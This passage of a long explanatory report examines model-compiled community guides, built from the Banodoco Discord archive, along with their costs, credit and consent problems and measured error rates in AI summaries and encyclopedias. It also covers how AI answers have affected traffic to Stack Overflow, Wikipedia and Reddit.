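| 9 | 4,232 | $3.55 | $0.84 |
| 10 | 8,644 | about $3.50 | $0.40 |
| 11 | 8,813 | $11.67 | $1.32 |
| 12 | 5,567 | $4.03 | $0.72 |
| 13 | 5,209 | $3.93 | $0.75 |
| 14 | 5,278 | about $3.00 | $0.57 |
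| Total | 37,839 | about $30 | $0.79 |

The jump in cost in week 11 probably came from the wiki's growth, since the model was reading existing pages along with the new messages. Shipley then gave it only the relevant pages, enlarged the portions and filtered out low-value messages. According to the log, these changes cut the cost by 45%, from $1.32 per 1,000 messages to $0.72. But that compares the most expensive full week with the one after it, and week 10 had cost less than either. The rate could also rise again as the relevant pages keep getting longer.

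At $0.72 per 1,000, the roughly 249,000 remaining messages would cost about $180, but *Progress Log* estimates about $60. The estimate probably used the rate from the earlier extraction, which cost $65 to $70 for about 316,000 messages, or about 21 cents per 1,000. At that rate, the remaining messages would cost a little over $50. A smaller number of remaining messages can't explain the gap, because wan_chatter alone received 128,531 messages between July and November 2025, and those would cost about $93 at the new rate.

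So $180 is the safer figure, though it excludes the cost of the second model's check. At the same rate, the whole archive of a million messages would cost about $750. These are small sums for a company, but Shipley already had to top up his account before he could continue. The log doesn't record how many hours anyone spent, and that time was probably worth more than the model fees.

### One member in a quarter of the tips

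The five most active members wrote about 205,000 messages between them, a fifth of the archive. Kijai wrote half of those, followed by pom with 34,000, Juampab12 with 26,000, spacepxl with 21,000 and Juan Gea with 20,000. The other 6,619 members averaged about 127 messages each.

Credits in the finished guide are a better measure of knowledge than message counts, since a member can write thousands of messages without solving anything. *Wan Video Ecosystem* credits 32 tips to members by name. Kijai, who wrote a tenth of the messages, is credited on eight of those tips, or a quarter, alone or with someone else. Kijai also wrote WanVideoWrapper, a popular add-on for running the Wan models, so some of these credits come from answering questions about Kijai's own software.

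Shipley saw that this could make compiling cheaper. In January he estimated that running the whole archive through Opus, Anthropic's more expensive model, would cost over $1,500, and that running about 100,000 well-chosen messages would cost $60 to $110. The groups he considered included Kijai's messages and 42,000 messages with three or more reactions. But an expert's replies are hard to follow without the questions, and a guide made mainly from them would reflect one person's preferences and blind spots. It would also lose much of its content if that person asked to be left out.

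### Credit, permission and the state of the project

The February guides credit members by putting usernames under many tips, but readers can't check the tips because the names don't link to the original messages. The hardware and settings tables mostly have no names. At one point the plan was to replace usernames with a label such as "Discord, Jan 2026" and a link where possible. That would have made checking easier but removed credit from the people who had worked out the answers. The April pages were supposed to keep the author and the date.

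Nothing in the log suggests that anyone asked the members before compiling their messages, or offered them a way to opt out. In *Banodoco Knowledge Base*, the introduction to the project's code, Shipley invites anyone who wants to help to join the server and get in touch, but this invitation doesn't ask members for permission. He also built a page ranking the twenty members who had written the most. Peter's help with the database shows that at least one prominent member supported the project, but he couldn't speak for 6,600 people. Members of other servers have objected to similar plans. In *Discord Channel archived to Github to query with LLM*, a thread on the forum for the note-taking program Obsidian, one user wrote that they would probably leave any server that did this deliberately.

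The project seems to have stalled after 6 April. A copy of *Progress Log* archived in June has no later entry, and its status line still lists seven of 59 weeks as done. Turning the new wiki into web pages was still on the to-do list, so the February guides remained the ones written for readers.

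## How reliable are compiled guides, and what do they leave out?

AutoDoc's pages on programming libraries were 96% correct, but Shipley's log includes no accuracy figure for the Banodoco guides, which came from much messier material. The best evidence on how often such guides contain errors comes from similar work, mainly conversation summaries and encyclopedia articles written by models.

### Seven kinds of error

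A model could make any of these errors when compiling posts from a hypothetical server for owners of two 3D printers, the Kestrel and the Kestrel Pro.

| Error | In the posts | In the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Nothing about warranties | "Changing the nozzle voids the warranty" |
| Merged entities | The Kestrel Pro can print nylon | "The Kestrel can print nylon" |
| Lost condition | Turn the fan off, but only on version 2 of the firmware | "Turn the fan off" |
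| Outdated advice | A 2023 tip to replace a faulty cable, which the maker has since fixed | "Replace the cable before first use" |
| Joke taken as fact | "Mine only behaves if I play it Mozart" | "Some users get better prints with background music" |
| One opinion presented as consensus | One member prefers glue to tape | "The community recommends glue" |
| Vanished dissent | Nine members like an add-on heater, and a tenth says it melted a bracket | "Members recommend the heater" |

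The WanAnimate error belongs in the second row. Merging is hardest to prevent when two things have the same name. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. If those articles call both the German city and a place in the United States "Dresden", the software treats them as one subject. Product nicknames in a chat log would presumably cause the same problem.

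*VASTU* (2026) tested whether models could tell which comments Reddit communities value. The models' typical mistakes included taking jokes and sarcasm literally. They also tended to rate short comments as poor, which is a worry for any pipeline that uses a model to filter posts.

A guide can reproduce a post faithfully and still be wrong, either because the advice is outdated or because the post contained a mistake from the start. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found a harmless example of such a mistake in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that reuses much of Wikipedia's text. Both sites' articles on an Indian power station contained the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

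"One member says the heater is safe" is accurate even if the heater is dangerous. If a guide shortens this to "The heater is safe," it turns the member's claim into its own and becomes responsible for any mistake. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of the conversation summaries they examined. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake. But a guide that drops "one member says" from every tip removes the reader's main clue about how far to trust each one.

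### How often summaries of conversations go wrong

Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, summarise 192 conversations between a person and a chatbot, each 4 to 20 turns long. Annotators found that 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination error and 29.7% left out a turn entirely.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts exaggerations, swapped speakers and events in the wrong order as hallucinations, along with outright inventions. When a summary contained a particular kind of error, it was usually in only one sentence. However, these were short conversations between two parties who took turns, which is about the easiest kind of dialogue to summarize. The model most often missed turns in the middle of a conversation, and its inventions came mostly at the end of the summary. If the same holds for batches of chat, a fix posted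 halfway through a batch is the most likely to be left out.

Human reviewers miss some of these errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) re-examined summary sentences that people had rated as faithful, drawn from two collections. It split each sentence into smaller claims and used five models to check them. All five flagged 13.9% of the sentences in one collection and 9.8% in the other as containing an unsupported claim. A person then inspected ten flagged sentences from each collection and confirmed four real errors in the first and five in the second, including missing qualifications and reversed conditions. That suggests a hidden error in roughly one approved sentence in twenty, though the estimate relies on only twenty inspected sentences. At that rate, a guide of 300 sentences could pass human review with about 15 errors.

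On-demand answers drawn from a fixed set of documents have similar problems. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 such answers: 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, which attaches explicit citations, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The samples are too small to rank the tools reliably, and all three tools have changed since.

### Minority views and the human voice

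Any summary leaves things out, but models may leave out some people's views more than others'. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes life, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the 1,000 opinions on each question, and a separate program, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion.

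People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Splitting the opinions at random instead gave a gap of only 0.001 or 0.002, so the effect is real but small. The scoring program agrees only moderately with human raters. A related test suggests that more text helps only up to a point, since the summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to work from.

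Leaving a lone dissenting report out of a technical guide could matter more than leaving out ten that agree, because the dissenter may be the only member with the same hardware as the reader. In a survey, a missed opinion only makes the summary slightly less representative.

In *Disentangling Threads*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people with experience analysing interviews and other texts what they would want from a model that analysed a forum. The study used a Reddit thread of about 320 comments on improving American schools. Two of the researchers labelled the comments by hand for topic, role in the discussion (such as a proposal or a disagreement) and type of reasoning (logic, experience or emotion), and put the labels into a mock-up of an analysis tool. In hour-long interviews, participants explored the raw thread for 15 minutes, then used the mock-up for 30 minutes, imagining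 that a model had produced the labels.

Participants liked being able to see every topic at once and jump to the comments they wanted. Their first worry was about the commenters. Most were wary of inaccurate or bad-faith comments, and one said the community "isn't necessarily a legitimized pool of people" with expertise in the subject. They wanted to know which commenters were teachers, parents or policymakers. But several saw that anonymity helped make the comments candid, and one hoped Reddit didn't hold such details at all.

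Participants also complained that summaries lose the human voice. One feared that a summary would "lose some of the fine details that make the difference". Others doubted that a model could understand emotions or lived experience, and wanted to read the whole comment. They preferred labels, highlighted passages and representative quotations, with the original text still visible.

This is evidence about what people want, not about how accurate a model would be. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and came from the researchers' own university. They were also researching opinions, where how someone phrases a view is part of the data, whereas a person with a jammed printer mostly wants the fix. Still, the doubt about expertise applies to guides, because a forum at least shows a member's past posts and the replies to them, while a compiled page may show neither.

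### Grokipedia's text and sources

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. It is the largest public test of a model-written reference work, though its maker, xAI, hasn't explained how it produces the articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of it within days. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but did this study independently.) They found that 56% of the articles were labelled as adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles averaged 0.90 for similarity in meaning to Wikipedia's versions, where 1 is identical, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some passages were copied word for word on pages that gave Wikipedia no credit, including the one about the power station.

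Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited about twice as many sources, but those sources were less reliable on average. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while sources they consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% and 2.9%. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, nine times the share on Wikipedia, and 42 citations led to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Wikipedia naturally does well by its own editors' standards, but Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on a separate set of reliability ratings combined from several expert sources.

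These figures describe version 0.1. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that all earlier studies covered that version and that version 0.2 is much less wordy. More recent data suggest that the difference in sourcing has lasted. An update to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had 20.5 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 24.0, and Grokipedia's share of academic sources was lower in 88% of the pairs. Triedman and Mantzarlis, however, had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. The results may differ because Triedman and Mantzarlis counted the most-cited sites across the whole encyclopedia, while *Epistemic Substitution* counted all citations in selected articles.

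### Are model-written articles accurate?

Saeed and Razniewski checked individual claims from Grokipedia's versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims and contradicted 1.8%, and the other 19.1% couldn't be settled. Articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory did better, with 86.0% of claims supported and 0.8% contradicted.

Both results call for caution because a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, did the judging and checked at most ten claims per article, although Grokipedia's articles averaged more than 7,000 words. It checked claims against Wikipedia, so it would count a true claim as unsettled if Wikipedia omitted it, and a false claim as true if Wikipedia contained the same error. The articles also covered some of the most discussed subjects in the world, which appear many times in a model's training data.

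GPT-5-mini did worse from memory on a random sample of its articles. Wikipedia had a page for only 57% of their subjects. Where a page existed, it supported 68.4% of the claims, while 30.5% could not be settled either way and contradictions stayed at 1.2%. More obscure subjects therefore mainly meant more claims that could not be checked, and how many of those were false is unknown. Tips from a private Discord server are even more obscure. The original message is often the only evidence for them, so a reader without a link to it cannot check them.

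Research agents have the advantage of sources, because they search the web and write a report on what they find. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of these agents in December 2025 against 100 recent "Good Articles", which Wikipedia's editors have reviewed against a set of standards. The researchers extracted the facts from each Wikipedia article and checked whether the agent's version included them.

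| System | Wikipedia's facts covered | Cited statements supported by their source | Statements contradicting Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.8% | 41.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.8% | 67.0% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.1% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 67.6% | 10.5% |

No system covered even a third of the facts. On parasitic ants, for example, the agents gave the general definitions but missed exact figures such as gene counts. The support figures are low partly because the checking program couldn't open some web pages. A more serious fault is that between 3% and 7% of statements directly contradicted the source they cited. These systems are a year old, and current ones would very likely do better. Compiling a guide is also easier in one respect, because the system already has the posts.

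Wikipedia itself has a problem with citations that don't support the text. Wiki Education, a charity that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 178. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff spent a month reading the flagged articles and found invented sources in only 7%. But more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. Most of these edits looked acceptable at a glance. The rate shouldn't be applied to compiled guides, because these articles came from novices pasting chatbot text, without the checks a pipeline can include, but it does show that someone has to open a cited source to know whether it supports the text.

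### Reddit Answers and medical advice

Reddit Answers is a tool that writes replies from Reddit users' posts. In October 2025, a healthcare worker posted in r/FamilyMedicine, a community for family doctors, and saw a link to an AI-written answer about chronic pain under the post. According to the worker's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'*, the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom, a plant extract. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* notes that US regulators warn against kratom because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction.

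The worker then asked about medical uses of heroin. Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin* reports that the tool pointed to a comment that read "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the tool also mixed accurate and potentially dangerous advice on fever in newborns.

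In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts, but Engadget reported no change to how the tool chose its sources. Moderators of health communities had complained that they couldn't switch the feature off or flag a bad answer, and Engadget saw no sign that Reddit planned to let them.

Someone did write the comment about heroin, so it would have passed a faithfulness check, as would a post planted to influence AI answers. The mistake was to offer one person's story as an answer to a medical question. Readers of the original thread would at least have seen whether anyone objected. A compiled guide could contain the same mistake, but its compiler can have a doctor read the page before publishing it or leave out medical advice altogether. Both are much harder when a model writes answers on the spot.

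Google also summarised strangers' health advice in a search feature called "What People Suggest", which it had withdrawn by March 2026. Critics had objected to the feature's use of amateur advice, but eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that Google said it was simplifying the results page. The withdrawal therefore isn't evidence that the feature did harm.

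### Human wikis have errors too

People also get things wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Grokipedia's 1.8% counts conflicts with Wikipedia rather than within Grokipedia, so the lower figure doesn't mean Grokipedia is more accurate. Some of those conflicts may come from errors in Wikipedia.

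Wikipedia has nevertheless done well against traditional reference works. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) describes an early study in which experts looked for mistakes in articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Larger replications suggest that Wikipedia has typically come to surpass general encyclopedias like *Britannica*. But few community wikis have nearly as many editors as Wikipedia.

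In a more direct comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that summaries written by people scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than models' summaries on four automatic measures of factual accuracy. Earlier research had found the opposite. The paper's explanation is that human writers often add true background from outside the text, which a check against the source alone counts as an error. Models add outside material too, but more of it is made up.

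Old threads also go stale, and nobody goes back to correct them, but a thread shows its date and sometimes a later reply saying that the fix no longer works. A guide that leaves those out can make a tip from 2021 look current. Still, many communities have no maintained wiki, so their realistic alternative to a flawed guide is asking around. An error in one sentence out of twenty might be tolerable in a page about video settings, but it wouldn't be in one about medicines.

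### Which checks help

Several checks have produced measurable but mostly modest benefits. Checking each statement against its post raised AutoDoc's correctness by about four percentage points. Saeed and Razniewski got a smaller gain by having the model write a fact sheet about each subject before the article. With otherwise identical settings, this raised the supported share of the claims they could settle from 94.7% to 96.2% and cut the share of all claims they couldn't settle from 6.0% to 3.4%. The fact sheets also made articles about a third more expensive. Giving the model more room to reason reduced accuracy because it added speculative details.

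Working in stages also seems to help models summarize threads. In *ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026), models listed the points in a discussion, ordered them sensibly, wrote several summaries and kept the best. With Claude 3 Sonnet, one measure of factual consistency rose from 38 to 56 out of 100 on Reddit threads and from 40 to 58 on Stack Overflow. But with GPT-4, a second measure hardly moved on Reddit and fell slightly on Stack Overflow. Both models date from 2024, and the threads averaged only eight to ten posts.

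A model can also help people find mistakes. Experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same amount of time when they used Semnani and colleagues' tool for detecting them. Such a tool would suit a compiled guide, where two pages may disagree because they draw on posts from different years, but it would miss an error that every page repeats.

Wiki Education's method takes more work. When Pangram flags a passage, staff remove it from the live article, and the editor must quote the source paragraph that supports each claim before restoring it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of students' text has fallen to just above 10% since warnings and training began in mid-2025. There was no comparison group, and the figure measures how much AI text students added, not how accurate their articles were. But including a quotation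 for every claim, as a commenter on Karpathy's page also suggested, would let a reviewer check a guide's tip in seconds.

Stricter checking can also reject accurate material. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model judged conversation summaries against a checklist based on human ratings, and passed 78.4% of those that people considered accurate. After the model revised the checklist on its own, it passed only 54.9%. A pipeline that deleted everything rejected under the revised checklist would lose nearly half its accurate material, so it would be safer to send doubtful statements to a community member who knows the subject.

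## Do AI answers and summaries draw readers and questions away from the sources?

Even an accurate guide can harm its source community if people read it instead of visiting or asking questions there. Researchers call this substitution, and Stack Overflow is their usual example. Programmers posted about 207,000 new questions there in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for online marketers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the site had other troubles too.

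### Stack Overflow's own figures

PPC Land's counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of the site's database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, ran the same query on data up to 24 October and got different figures for every month that both list.

| Month | Questions, counted in August 2026 | Questions, counted in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
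| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives a different figure for March 2014, 207,189, based on data from the site's official API instead.

Deletions explain part of the difference, because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. The figure for July 2026 fell by almost a fifth between the two counts, while the figure for March 2014 fell by only 35. But deletions can't explain why the figures for December 2025 and June 2026 rose, and neither article explains the increases. Still, both columns of the table show a fall of more than 99% since March 2014.

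Old question counts add to the confusion. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, of which about 17,900 remain, and calculates a fall of 76.5% since ChatGPT's release. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) still reported a drop of "nearly 76%" in July 2026, when the actual drop was about 99%.

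### Two declines at different speeds

The site was shrinking well before ChatGPT. Its users asked 2.18 million questions in 2016, its busiest year, and 1.34 million in 2022. The monthly count fell by an average of about 0.6% a month between March 2014 and November 2022, and has fallen by nearly 10% a month since then.

Many people blame the earlier decline on how the site treated newcomers. PPC Land cites research finding that 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that around 2020 programmers began joining groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking was less daunting. The archive may also have reduced the need to ask, because its millions of answered questions already covered most of the common ones.

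PPC Land points out that complaints about moderation were already old by 2022, yet people still posted more than 1.3 million questions that year. So moderation can't easily explain the sudden collapse, though it could have sped it up. A programmer who expected a stranger to close their question as a duplicate had good reason to leave once a chatbot could answer it in seconds.

To estimate ChatGPT's share of Stack Overflow's decline, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the figures from before an event, extend it past the event, and treat the gap between the line and the actual figures as the effect. This method allows for a decline already under way, but it can't separate the event's effect from that of other changes around the same time. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* mentions some of these changes in the notes to a chart of the site's questions, including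 a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's policy on AI-written posts, and warns against attributing the whole fall to AI.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of questions disappeared. They sampled 30 Python programming questions for each day from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had a language model label each one basic, intermediate or advanced. The share labeled basic fell from an average of 33.5% before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release, while the share labeled advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%.

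These are shares of a shrinking total, so the last three columns below apply them to Cornelißen's counts for the whole site. The results are only rough, because the shares describe Python questions and don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share in late 2025 | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 | 99% |
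| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | 97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 | 86% |

By these figures, people asked about 14,000 fewer advanced questions a month than before, even though the share of questions that were advanced more than tripled. Han and colleagues are referring to this share when they write that difficult questions increased.

The labels are also less certain than the percentages make them look. Four people labelled 324 questions by hand, and Han and colleagues checked the model against the 124 on which all four agreed, so its accuracy on borderline questions is largely untested. As a second measure of difficulty, they counted the branches and decision points in the code that people posted. By the end of 2025, this measure had risen only 4.9% above its earlier trend across 13 programming languages, a much smaller increase than the labels showed.

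A more useful finding for small communities is that, across 30 programming languages, those with the most questions before ChatGPT tended to lose questions fastest afterwards. Earlier volume explains only about 23% of the variation between languages, but the pattern fits the idea that chatbots answer best where they had the most text to learn from. Han and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift in subjects, which makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation.

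Stack Overflow's management accepts part of this account. In a reply to the headlines, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company reported that 64% of respondents to its latest survey visited less often for simple questions. It said developers also reported asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check answers from AI. The survey collected 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026), but it probably underrepresents programmers who have stopped using the site. If developers are asking more advanced questions, they aren't posting them on the public site in anything close to the old numbers.

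### Did askers become answerers?

Substitution might also change what the remaining members do. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted Stack Overflow users by their behaviour in the year before ChatGPT. Users with at least ten posts counted as habitual askers if 80% or more of their posts were questions, and as habitual answerers if 80% or more were answers. Only 1.2% of users were habitual askers and 2.2% habitual answerers, because about 95% had posted fewer than ten times. The researchers then followed all the users until November 2023.

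When ChatGPT came out, the askers' average number of questions dropped slightly, and their average number of answers rose by 0.175 from 1.1. Their answers also became a little more like ChatGPT's, and the share that other users accepted immediately fell by two percentage points. The habitual answerers wrote fewer answers, but their accepted share rose by about two percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also counted the habitual askers who wrote answers. Before ChatGPT, 7,308 of them had written at least one. Afterwards 3,413 did, of whom only 611 were new to answering. Some askers did take up answering with a chatbot's help, but the average went up largely because those who stopped answering had written few answers each, while the more active ones stayed.

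The sorting also makes the result vulnerable to regression to the mean. People who ask or answer unusually many questions one year tend to do less of it the next, regardless of outside events. Kim and colleagues sorted users by their activity in the year that ended the day ChatGPT came out, so this drift would begin at the same time as any effect of ChatGPT, and an interrupted time series would count it as part of that effect. The drift would also produce much the same pattern, with askers asking less and answering more. Sorting users by an earlier year and following them through the next would show how large the drift normally is.

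Other studies disagree about who is leaving. The News International reports that Kenny Ching, of the University of Auckland, tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found users with high reputations withdrawing at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Beijing Normal University of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while committed regulars barely changed. The two studies covered different sites and periods and defined their groups differently, so both could be right. A small community might take longer to notice a loss of newcomers than a loss of regulars, since the regulars would carry on until some of them left for other reasons.

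### Wikipedia's readers

Counts of new questions don't measure reading, since people could keep using Stack Overflow's archive even if the site lost nearly all its new questions. Wikipedia provides better evidence about readers. PPC Land, using data from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that human traffic fell by 8% over a year. Total visits still rose, because visits from automated programs that collect web pages rose by more than human visits fell.

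The 8% has no comparison group, so it could reflect anything that changed that year, including young people's habits and search engines' page layouts. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing articles within Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that their study covered popular, recently created articles, and that those more similar to what ChatGPT produces lost more views after its release than less similar ones. There was weaker evidence that people also edited the more similar articles less.

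Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results, with links to some of the sources. Google introduced them for all American users in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers could therefore compare the same article in two languages to see whether visits from search engines fell more in English.

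This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. The table gives the average monthly visits per article from search engines, for roughly half a million pairs of articles in each comparison.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, paired with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
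| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, paired with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits fell in every edition, so the 15.7% drop in English can't all be due to the AI summaries. If the English edition's visits had fallen at the same rate as the German edition's, it would have kept 89.2% of them. It kept 84.3%, which is 5.45% fewer visits than expected. The same calculation with the French edition gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Some articles still cite the project's older estimate of about 15%.

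The calculation assumes that the language editions would have risen and fallen together if Google had changed nothing. The researchers had only five earlier months to check this against, and the editions matched fairly well but not perfectly. The result would become statistically unclear if the editions had drifted apart for other reasons by a little over a third of the largest month-to-month discrepancy in that earlier period, which is not a wide margin. The later period also included an American presidential election, the Paris Olympics and a European football championship in Germany, any of which could have affected one language more than another. A comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.5%. The researchers use this figure only to support the direction of the effect, but it also shows that the estimated size depends heavily on the comparison.

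However, the 5% loss is an average that includes many searches that never produced a summary. More than half of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States, some in countries that got summaries only in August 2024 or later, and Google showed them for only some searches. The loss must have been greater on searches that did produce a summary. PPC Land reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% on the searches where they appeared. The experiment covered websites in general rather than Wikipedia.

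Google disputes the Wikipedia study's measure of search referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The measure is imperfect because it counts direct visits from all search engines, not only Google, which has about 90% of the market, and leaves out any further pages those visitors open. Leaving out those pages probably makes the total loss look smaller than it was. Google has also argued that its summaries lead people to search more and send them to helpful pages. After the Pew Research Center found that people clicked much less when a summary appeared, Google complained of a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. That objection doesn't apply to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study, which used Wikipedia's own traffic records rather than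 a sample of searches.

### Why Reddit held up

Reddit's programming communities discuss many of the same subjects as Stack Overflow but didn't decline in the same way after ChatGPT. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) attribute this to Reddit's stronger social fabric, according to the review of earlier work in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). On this view, people who come partly for company have a reason to stay even when a machine can answer their questions. This is plausible, but the two sites differ in other ways. Stack Overflow's rules discouraged conversation and led to duplicate questions being closed, which gave members less chance to form ties and made the site more frustrating for newcomers.

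*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested Reddit more strictly, comparing 26 communities where people mainly seek information with 90 hobby communities of similar size over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posting in the informational communities didn't fall, and the data rule out any decline greater than 3.4%. Earlier studies had estimated declines of 8% to 25%. AI-written posts didn't replace enough human ones to hide a decline of the size previously reported for Reddit. Their share rose only two or three percentage points more than in the hobby communities, and hiding even the smallest of those declines would have taken 5.1 points.

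The same paper ran its analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. It found that different types of community had been diverging all along, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. A study without a good comparison group could mistake that divergence for the effect of AI. This is a serious problem for modest estimates based on a few months of data. It matters much less for Stack Overflow's later collapse from 109,000 questions a month to 1,000, which is too large for a divergence of a few per cent to explain. The Reddit data cover only ChatGPT's early months, and chatbots have since become far more capable and more widely used.

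Zhang and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries increased activity on Reddit. Google allows its summaries to cite ordinary communities but not those devoted to adult material, although both appear in normal search results, so the researchers used the adult communities as a comparison group. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and took 15 August 2024, when Google extended the summaries to six more countries, as the starting point. Relative to the adult communities, ordinary ones gained 12.0% more comments a day and 12.4% more people commenting. The summaries had no clear effect on the number of new posts.

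| Community size (subscribers) | Extra comments a day | Increase in comments | Increase in people commenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 238 | 0.7 | 49% | 61% |
| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | 56% | 77% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | 36% | 42% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% | 9% |

Adult communities are an awkward comparison because many of them mainly share pictures, and they averaged about 32 comments a day at the start, against 105 in ordinary ones. About a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a fall in comments in adult communities rather than a rise in ordinary ones. Anything else that brought people to Reddit's ordinary communities that year, but not to its adult ones, would also count as an effect of the summaries.

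If the finding is right, the difference from Wikipedia may be due to how visible each site already was in search results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Wikipedia already ranked near the top of ordinary results, whereas Reddit often didn't, and that Google's summaries cite Reddit heavily. A summary that cites a little-known forum can introduce it to people who would never have found it, but a site that is already prominent has little exposure to gain and may lose clicks. That would also explain why smaller communities had the largest proportional gains.

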